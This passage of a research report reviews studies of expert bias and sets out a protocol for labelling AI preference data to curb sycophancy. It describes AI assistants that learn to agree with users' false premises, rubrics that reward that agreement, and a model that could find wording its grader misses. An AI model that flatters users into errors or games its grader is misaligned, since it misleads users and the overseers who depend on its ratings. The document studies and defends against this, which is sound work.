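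In one problem, the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve near the Mexican border. Participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing junk or debris. Half of them read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally, and half read that they were construction workers building a border fence. In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, which supported abortion in one version and opposed it in the other. The parties' identities had no bearing on what either law meant.

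Kahan and colleagues also asked participants four questions about their values, then estimated how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values.

| | Average effect of values (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 | −17 to 7 |

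Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found a violation when the defendants were aid workers and 41% when they were building the fence. Those who favoured equality and community showed the opposite pattern, with 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the fence builders. Judges showed no comparable split, though their interval includes effects of up to 7 points, about a third of the public's 22. The result for lawyers is less certain, because the data fit a 5-point effect about as well as no effect. Law students fall between the public and the legal professionals, as expected if legal training makes the difference, but their interval includes both zero and the public's effect.

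The judges' opinions on the risks of climate change and legal marijuana divided along the same lines as the public's, so they were not simply less political than other people. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience teach people which facts matter in a legal case, much as thousands of hours of chess teach players to recognise a strong position. This skill does not help them judge climate risks.

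The two problems suited the judges, though. Ignoring who the parties are is part of their job, and most lawyers and judges agreed on the answers, which left less room for their values to matter. Kahan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which judges' politics did not influence their rulings on evidence but did influence their views on whether the death penalty was constitutional, a question on which the law calls for moral judgment.

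Resisting political bias doesn't mean resisting every bias, either. In the sentencing experiments, the prosecutor's demand influenced experienced and inexperienced judges about equally.

A lawyer comparing two answers to a legal question would probably be less swayed than a crowdworker by whether the client seemed sympathetic. It is harder to predict how she would judge an answer that contradicted something most lawyers wrongly believe, because neither problem tested this.

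### Reviewers who know the work best

Expertise can also create bias. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of active scientists score grant applications. A reviewer who works on the same subject as the applicant may be better at spotting a good proposal, but she may also want more money for her subject. In the working paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2013) measured both effects in 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

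A higher success rate for applicants close to the reviewers doesn't prove bias. If committees fund only proposals they are confident about, better information alone could raise the rate. Li therefore compared how closeness affected strong and weak proposals. The method is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| Reviewers | Weak proposals funded | Strong proposals funded | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
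| Distant from the applicant's work | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |
| Close and biased, but no better informed | 25% | 35% | 30% | 10 points |
| Close and better informed, but unbiased | 15% | 35% | 25% | 20 points |
| Close, biased and better informed | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20 points |

Bias raises the chance of funding for weak and strong proposals alike. Better information widens the gap between them. Li's regression estimates both at once:

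chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + k × (quality × closeness)

Here c measures the bias and k measures how much better close reviewers are at recognising quality. The full version also adjusts for things like the applicant's record and how selective the committee was.

To use this equation, Li also needed to know the quality of rejected proposals. NIH applicants often submit research that is nearly finished and publish it even if they don't get the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to papers by the same scientist on the same topic, published no later than a year after the review. She then counted the citations those papers received. Funded and unfunded applications with similar scores had similar counts, so the grants don't seem to have inflated the measure.

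Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. But good scientists get cited more, so closeness could just reflect quality. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by about half a percentage point, whatever the proposal's quality. This advantage is small compared with the average chance of 21%, and is roughly what an applicant would gain from improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at recognising quality when at least one permanent member had cited the applicant. Every 100 extra citations then raised the chance of funding by 1.09 percentage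 points, compared with 0.67 otherwise.

Overall, the better information helped slightly more than the bias hurt. Li estimated that ignoring these connections would have reduced the citations and publications from funded research by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits "weakly dominate" the drawbacks. The American Economic Association's summary, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at about 3%.

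This supports using specialists, but all the reviewers were scientists, so the estimate doesn't show how scientists compare with lay people. Citations also come from the same community as the reviewers. If a whole field overrates a fashionable theory, papers about it will be cited often, and a committee that funds that research will look well informed. Li acknowledges a similar problem, that some scientists' work may attract citations because they are famous.

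Specialists sometimes judge work close to their own more harshly than other reviewers do. Gallo (2016) reports in a conference presentation that reviewers with more expertise tended to judge grant applications more harshly, but notes that earlier results conflict. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose knowledge was closer to the proposal were also harsher. Hiding the applicant's identity may have removed some favouritism, or specialists may notice more faults.

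### Feeling expert and reasoning well

Experts may also be harder to persuade because they feel they already know the answer. *Time for an Update* (Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz, 2024) studied this feeling in 297 people not trained in psychology. Participants read 20 claims, for example that hungry people are more cooperative than full ones. They estimated how likely each claim was to be true and rated their own expertise on the topic. They then saw the results of four to 12 invented studies, shown as ticks and crosses, and estimated the likelihood again.

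The researchers calculated how much weight people gave to the studies, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means adopting the share of positive results as one's new estimate. This weight was about 0.31 lower for people at the top of the self-rated expertise scale than for people at the bottom. For example, someone who starts at 30% and sees that 80% of the studies support the claim would end at 60% with a weight of 0.6, but at 45% with a weight of 0.3.

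These participants were not experts, though people often cite results like this as evidence that experts are stubborn. Schreiner and colleagues had searched the literature to confirm that nobody had studied the claims, so high ratings probably reflected overconfidence. People who scored better on a test of scientific literacy gave the studies slightly more weight, but education made no clear difference. An expert might also be right to change her view less, because she has more earlier evidence to weigh against the new studies. The experiment had no correct answers to check this against.

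General reasoning ability doesn't seem to reduce bias. In *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2019) ran three online experiments with a total of 2,299 American adults who supported or opposed the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 health insurance law. Each participant read about a study that found either that the law had improved young adults' access to health care or that it had not. The two studies used similar methods, but participants rated the evidence more highly when they liked the result.

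Participants also took an 11-question test of scientific reasoning. The table shows how many points higher, on a seven-point scale, people with low and high test scores would rate the welcome evidence, calculated from Drummond and Fischhoff's regressions.

| | Test score of 4 | Test score of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Second experiment | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Third experiment | 0.36 | 0.86 |

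Better reasoners were more biased in all three experiments, but the difference was clearly significant only in the third and narrowly missed significance in the second. The safer conclusion is that they were no less biased. Drummond and Fischhoff had earlier found that people with more education and scientific knowledge held more polarised beliefs on controversial scientific topics. Skilled reasoners may be better at finding reasons to keep the beliefs they prefer.

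According to Kahan and colleagues, judges score well above average on a standard test of careful thinking, but among the public this skill tends to go with more political polarisation. Something more specific than reasoning skill probably protected the judges from such polarisation.

Drummond and Fischhoff also tested whether people would be fairer if they took the reasoning test before reading the article. This made them more critical of all the evidence in the first experiment, but not in the other two. Taking the test first never significantly reduced the preference for welcome evidence.

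In the third experiment, some participants also received instructions to apply their scientific thinking to the article. Their ratings of welcome and unwelcome evidence differed by 0.39 points, compared with 0.83 for people who took the test afterwards. But the difference was 0.49 among people who took the test first without the instructions, so the instructions may have added little. The researchers tried them in only one experiment, and repeating it would be more useful than offering another explanation of why they might work.

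Participants were less biased when they answered a specific question. In the second and third experiments, they had to pick the best criticism of the study from three options, and they did about equally well whether or not they liked its result. They could see the flaw in a study whose result they liked, but they still rated that study more highly. This fits Koehler's finding that scientists' beliefs influenced general judgments more than analytical ones.

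### Experts as judges of their own bias

Experts often don't seem to know when they are biased, so companies can't rely on them to skip the questions where they are. Most of the junior lawyers who rolled loaded dice called the number irrelevant, and most of the economists who saw famous names said only substance should count, but both groups were influenced anyway.

Neither study included a lay group, so these results don't show that experts are more blind to their own bias than lay people. Other people's accusations of bias aren't a reliable guide either. In polls cited by Kahan and colleagues, about three-quarters of Americans said that judges base decisions on their personal political views, but the team's own experiment found no sign of this in two politically charged cases.

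### When does expertise help?

The results are easier to reconcile when sorted by whether the task is within the expert's training, how quickly she gets feedback on her mistakes, and whether her profession is divided on the question. The feedback entries are rough judgments because none of these studies measured feedback.

| Task | Inside training? | Quick feedback? | Profession divided? | Result |
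|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting two laws | Yes | Sometimes, through appeals | Mostly not | No clear political bias among judges or lawyers |
| Judging climate and marijuana risks | No | No | Not relevant | Judges divided like the public |
| Ruling on the death penalty | Yes | No | Yes | Judges' politics mattered |
| Choosing NIH grants | Yes | No, it takes years | Often, over which subjects matter most | Close reviewers were better informed and more biased |
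| Diagnosing an invented patient | Yes | Sometimes | Not clearly | Psychiatrists were no more accurate than students |

The evidence is strongest that experts are less biased when the task falls within their training, because Kahan and colleagues tested the same judges on legal and non-legal questions. A company that hires a cardiologist should therefore not assume that she will be fairer than a crowdworker about nutrition, let alone politics. It can be hard to tell from a job title which tasks fall within an expert's training. An answer about whether a city should ban sugary drinks contains medical claims the cardiologist can judge, but also economic and moral claims that her training may do little to help her judge.

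The case for quick feedback is mostly theoretical. Kahan and colleagues favour the view that experts develop good judgment by reviewing their successes and failures. A weather forecaster can do this every day, while an NIH reviewer may wait years to find out whether a project succeeded. A psychiatrist may never learn that a patient got a different diagnosis at another clinic. Without such corrections, experience can make an expert more confident in a mistaken habit. A proper test would compare experts who do similar work but learn about their errors at different speeds.

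Better training may not resolve disagreement among experts. Two well-informed economists can disagree about the minimum wage partly because they value different things, as Jafari's psychiatrists did. Having several economists rate the same answers would reveal such disagreement, but not a mistake that nearly all of them share.

### A smaller bias or a more accurate belief?

Experts can give better ratings than crowdworkers for two reasons. They may have more accurate priors, meaning they hold fewer false beliefs before seeing the new evidence, or they may be less biased, meaning they are more willing to choose an answer that contradicts what they believe.

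An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose raters who already believe the truth choose the accurate answer 90% of the time. Raters who hold a false belief choose the accurate answer 20% of the time if they are strongly biased, and 60% of the time if they are more open to correction. On both questions below, 60% of crowdworkers hold the false belief. Among experts, 10% hold it on the settled question and 80% on the question where the profession is wrong.

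| Raters | Accurate answer chosen, settled question | Accurate answer chosen, profession wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, strongly biased | 48% | 48% |
| Crowdworkers, more open to correction | 72% | 72% |
| Experts, strongly biased | 83% | 34% |
| Experts, more open to correction | 87% | 66% |

On the settled question, either improvement helps. Where the profession is wrong, strongly biased experts do worse than crowdworkers, and only openness to correction helps. The example assumes that being open to correction doesn't make people easier to talk out of true beliefs. That assumption may be optimistic, since in Chanda's experiment about a third of the dermatology physicians who started with the right answer gave it up after seeing wrong advice.

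Kahan and colleagues provide evidence that experts are less biased. Judges and lawyers read the same facts as members of the public, and their values influenced them less. Li found that experts were better informed but also more biased. Neither study measured how experts respond when an accurate answer contradicts a false belief that most of their profession shares.

A company screening raters could easily miss the difference between the two groups of experts in the example. Screening tests tend to use questions with known answers, on which the groups score 83% and 87%. The groups score 34% and 66% on the question their profession gets wrong, but if a test included that question, its answer key would probably be wrong too.

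## Which ways of collecting expert judgments reduce the bias?

A company may not be able to tell which experts are open to correction, but it can control what raters see, when they see it and what they judge. Researchers have mostly tested such controls on lay people or in other kinds of work, so it is uncertain how well they would work for experts comparing model answers.

### Hiding the user's opinion

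Suppose a user writes that he is allergic to eggs and so can't have a flu vaccine, and asks how else to avoid flu. Many physicians once learned to be cautious about egg allergy, but American guidance now says that people with the allergy can have any flu vaccine that suits their age and health. Answer A accepts his premise and recommends masks and handwashing, while Answer B tells him he can probably have the vaccine.

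To reduce raters' tendency to agree with the user, a company could show them a neutral version of the user's question, such as "How can someone with an egg allergy avoid flu?" This keeps the medical fact raters need but removes the conclusion they might want to endorse.

The closest test comes from peer review. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) describes two comparisons between reviewers who could see authors' names and reviewers who couldn't. At a medical conference, reviewers who saw the names favoured authors from prestigious institutions. At a computing conference, they were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies. Hiding names therefore seems to reduce deference to authors.

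A user's opinion is harder to hide than a name, because answers often repeat it. If Answer A begins "Since you can't have the vaccine", the rater knows what the user thinks, so the company would have to edit out such phrases. Raters also need to know what the user believed to judge how well an answer corrects him. One solution is to have them judge accuracy first, from the neutral version, and tone later, from the full conversation.

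Having someone other than the user rate the answers ends author-coupled labelling. But the rater may still want to please the user, and so needs the neutral version too.

### Recording beliefs and balancing panels

Hiding the user's opinion doesn't stop raters from favoring answers that match their own. To address this, a company could ask each physician beforehand how likely she thinks it is that egg allergy rules out a flu vaccine. It could then check whether the physicians' choices follow their beliefs, and avoid a panel dominated by one school of thought. Recording the beliefs won't make any physician less biased.

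Suppose the evidence on surgery for a knee injury is divided, and surgeons choose the answer that recommends an operation 80% of the time, while physiotherapists choose it 30% of the time (these percentages are invented). On a panel with four surgeons for every physiotherapist, that answer wins 70% of comparisons. On a panel with equal numbers of each, it wins 55%, so the reward model learns a much weaker preference for surgery.

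Balancing a panel between opposing views makes its ratings less accurate when the question is already settled, as would happen if half the seats were reserved for physicians who still believe the old rule about eggs. Whoever decides which questions are still open may hold the outdated belief too. A company also cannot balance a panel when nearly every expert makes the same mistake.

### Revealing information in stages

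Forensic laboratories try to prevent anchoring with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence from the crime before she sees anything about the suspect. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. In an expanded version, the examiner starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. The procedure also limits how far examiners can revise their findings after seeing the suspect's sample.

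Without such an order, an examiner may notice a feature in the suspect's fingerprint and then "find" it in a smudged print from the crime scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI emphasized this order more partly because an official inquiry had found this kind of circular reasoning in the bureau's wrongful identification of Brandon Mayfield.

Delaying irrelevant information may not stop it from biasing raters. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss their experiment in which 308 lay people used a standard scoring tool to help judge an invented offender's risk of reoffending. Irrelevant details about the case biased their judgments equally whether participants read them before or after using the tool. This happened even though the researchers had told everyone the correct score from the tool.

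Two critics objected that the procedure calls for withholding irrelevant information altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that forensic psychologists often have no clear rule about what is relevant. For the egg question the rule is fairly clear, since the user's opinion matters for judging tone but not for judging whether the vaccine is safe. The company should therefore lock the accuracy scores before it shows raters the user's opinion, because the opinion may still sway raters who can revise their scores afterwards.

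Evaluators should also see a machine's draft or score late, if at all. In a simulated police search described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought a face looked more like the culprit's when software had supposedly given it a high similarity score, although the scores were random.

### Does working alone first protect people?

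*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people resist a faulty AI better if they have first done the task without it. In the third experiment, 197 people recruited online judged whether invented tissue samples showed a disease, by checking which of two cell colours was more common. A mock AI gave good advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type. Half the participants judged 40 samples alone and then 40 with the AI, and the rest started with the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged the type the AI got wrong.

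| Order | First 40 samples | Second 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Judging these samples alone before using the AI did not visibly protect people from its errors. People who had judged nearly all of them correctly on their own made as many errors with the AI as people who had used it from the start. Those who began with the AI also kept making its errors after it was removed, even though 81% of participants noticed that it made mistakes. So a company that trains raters on machine-labelled examples could pass on the machine's errors even if it later hides the machine's labels.

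However, these participants practised on one set of samples and got advice on another. Committing to an answer on each sample before seeing the AI's, as Chanda's physicians did, would probably protect people better.

Committing to an answer early may also make a rater more attached to it if it is wrong. A physician who has written that egg allergy rules out the vaccine may want to stay consistent, or may remember the reasons she gave more easily than the reasons against. If Answer A then matches hers, she may treat it as independent confirmation, as the pathologists in Rosbach's study seem to have done with AI estimates close to their own.

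A company could reduce this risk by asking the expert for a probability instead of a yes or no, asking weeks in advance and among many other claims, and hiding her earlier answer while she rates. These precautions are plausible, but the experiments on working alone first did not test them.

Warning people about AI errors is easier than hiding the AI's advice, but less effective. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings made people less likely to copy an AI's bias. But people who got both a warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

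### Setting the standard before seeing the conclusion

Some journals have referees judge a study's question and methods, and decide whether to publish it, before anyone knows the results. A referee then can't mark down the methods because she dislikes the results. This would have prevented the gap in Mahoney's experiment. But a referee could still favour the kinds of question or method her own side prefers.

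A rater can't judge a medical answer without reading its conclusion, but she can judge some of its evidence without seeing the results. If Answer B cites a study of people with egg allergies who had the vaccine, the company could first show her the study's design without its results and ask how much she would trust it. This takes time, so it makes most sense for disputed claims.

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers. Writing it before anyone sees the answers makes it harder for raters to adjust their standards to favour an answer they like. A rubric also replaces one general judgment with several specific ones. In Koehler's studies, beliefs influenced specific judgments less than general ones. However, raters have to score each item. Aczel and colleagues report that randomised studies in medicine found no improvement in reviews when journals only reminded reviewers to use checklists.

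A rubric, like HealthBench's criteria, can also contain its author's mistaken beliefs. If a physician who learned the old rule wrote the criterion "warns that egg allergy rules out the flu vaccine", the whole panel would penalise Answer B.

A rubric can reward agreement even when nobody intended it to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small language model on scores from an AI judge that applied either one of these rubrics or a rubric for the opposite value.

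After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposites. Models trained to show the value did so more often for all 20 values, and the difference grew during training. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause the problem, and the direction varied when they picked values at random. A sensible precaution is to test each rubric on an answer that correctly contradicts a user and see whether the answer loses points.

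An easier remedy for confirmation bias is to ask the rater to consider the opposite. Before deciding, she lists reasons her preferred answer might be wrong, or asks herself whether she would accept the same evidence if it pointed the other way. This might make her check both answers equally carefully. But she has to think of the reasons herself, so a physician who has never heard of the new guidance on eggs can't include it.

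### Letting AI systems argue both sides

In a debate, two AI systems supply the opposing reasons. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They recorded a first answer, then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. Both kinds of AI could cite sources.

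| Format | Participants' views | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy equally, by about seven points, for sceptics and people with mainstream views. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over the single adviser was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance). This is because the single adviser made people with mainstream views less accurate.

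The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the others, so their general views can't have made them much less accurate on these claims. The experiment is therefore a fairly weak test of whether debate can correct a strongly held false belief.

One-sided challenges can reduce accuracy. When the single adviser argued against participants' first answers, about 75% of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but about 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Because more participants had been right to begin with, overall accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Asking an expert to argue only against her own view could do similar damage if she is usually right.

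In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of similar starting points by arranging each condition so that about half the participants began with a false general belief. The experiments tested 507 non-experts on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

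This supports debate, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

Combining several people's judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues counted independent votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Companies should therefore probably collect their panel's votes separately.

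AI judges are not a reliable replacement for human judges. When not instructed to hold any beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Neither study tested experts, who may be harder to persuade or better at spotting a bad argument. Debate could be especially useful when most of a panel shares a mistake, because one debater has to present the evidence against it, though the panel must be willing to listen.

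### Correcting the data afterwards

Companies can also adjust preference data they already have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often users' claims are valid and reweighting the comparisons before training. They did not test this, but an invented example shows how it could help.

Suppose the answer that agrees with a claim wins 70% of 900 comparisons where the claim is true and 40% of 100 comparisons where the claim is false. It wins 67% overall, so a reward model that can't reliably tell true claims from false ones will learn to favour agreement. If each comparison about a false claim counts nine times, the overall figure falls to 55%.

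Reweighting only works if raters usually reject the agreeing answer when the user is wrong. If the agreeing answer won 80% of the comparisons about false claims, the same weights would raise its overall share from 71% to 75%.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. On prompts with a false premise, training would use:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the premise and 0 if it doesn't, so λ is a penalty for agreeing. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is:

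λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If every answer within a group gets the same reward, λ is the reward gap between the two groups. In the earlier example where 60% of raters shared the user's error, the gap was 0.26 and training raised agreement from 30% to 42%. Subtracting 0.26 from the reward of every agreeing answer would keep agreement at 30%.

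The penalty changes the rest of the training as little as possible. But it only prevents an increase, so the assistant in the example would still endorse the error 30% of the time. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one shared penalty, which holds agreement steady on average. They tested neither version, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

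To apply the penalty, a company needs to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer builds on the premise without saying "you're right", as Answer A does. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples when deciding whether agreement was inappropriate. But the grader's accuracy could fall if it were used in training, because the model would be rewarded for finding wording that the grader misses.

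The company also has to know which premises are false. If its experts believe the old rule about eggs, they won't mark the user's premise as false, and Answer A won't be penalised. Worse, they might mark the opposite premise as false, and training would then penalise an assistant for agreeing with a user who correctly said he could have the vaccine.

### A labelling protocol for the egg-allergy question

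The table combines these remedies into an illustrative protocol for the flu vaccine question. Some steps have much stronger evidence than others.

| Step | What the company does | Bias it targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks earlier, asks physicians for the probability that each of 50 medical claims is true, including the one about eggs | Self-agreement, by making it measurable |
| 2 | Picks five physicians from different specialties and generations, none of whom wrote the prompt | Self-agreement |
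| 3 | Has another physician write a rubric from current guidance before seeing the answers, and a colleague check it | Confirmation bias |
| 4 | Shows the five raters the neutral question and edited answers, with no machine scores | User-agreement, anchoring and automation bias |
| 5 | Has them check the main claims in both answers against sources and score accuracy | Confirmation bias |
| 6 | Fixes those scores, then shows the full conversation and asks about tone | User-agreement and anchoring |
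| 7 | If the raters disagree with each other or with the guidance, shows them a short debate and has them vote again separately | Self-agreement |
| 8 | Records that the premise is false, with a source, for reweighting or a penalty | Any remaining bias towards agreement |

The rubric has to say that a good answer mentions the vaccine. Once the company has removed "Since you can't have the vaccine" from Answer A, the rest is sound advice about masks and handwashing. Raters would find nothing false in it, and might not otherwise notice that the vaccine is missing.

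Suppose one rater gave the old rule a 90% probability in step 1. She may change her mind when she checks the guidance in step 5. If she still prefers Answer A, the company can see that her choice matches her earlier belief. The debate then gives her another chance to reconsider. The company should keep her votes from before and after the debate, because a change could be a correction or a mistake.

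The company should use the tone scores only to choose between answers that are equally accurate. If it added them to the accuracy scores, an answer that warmly endorses the user's mistake could outscore one that bluntly corrects it.
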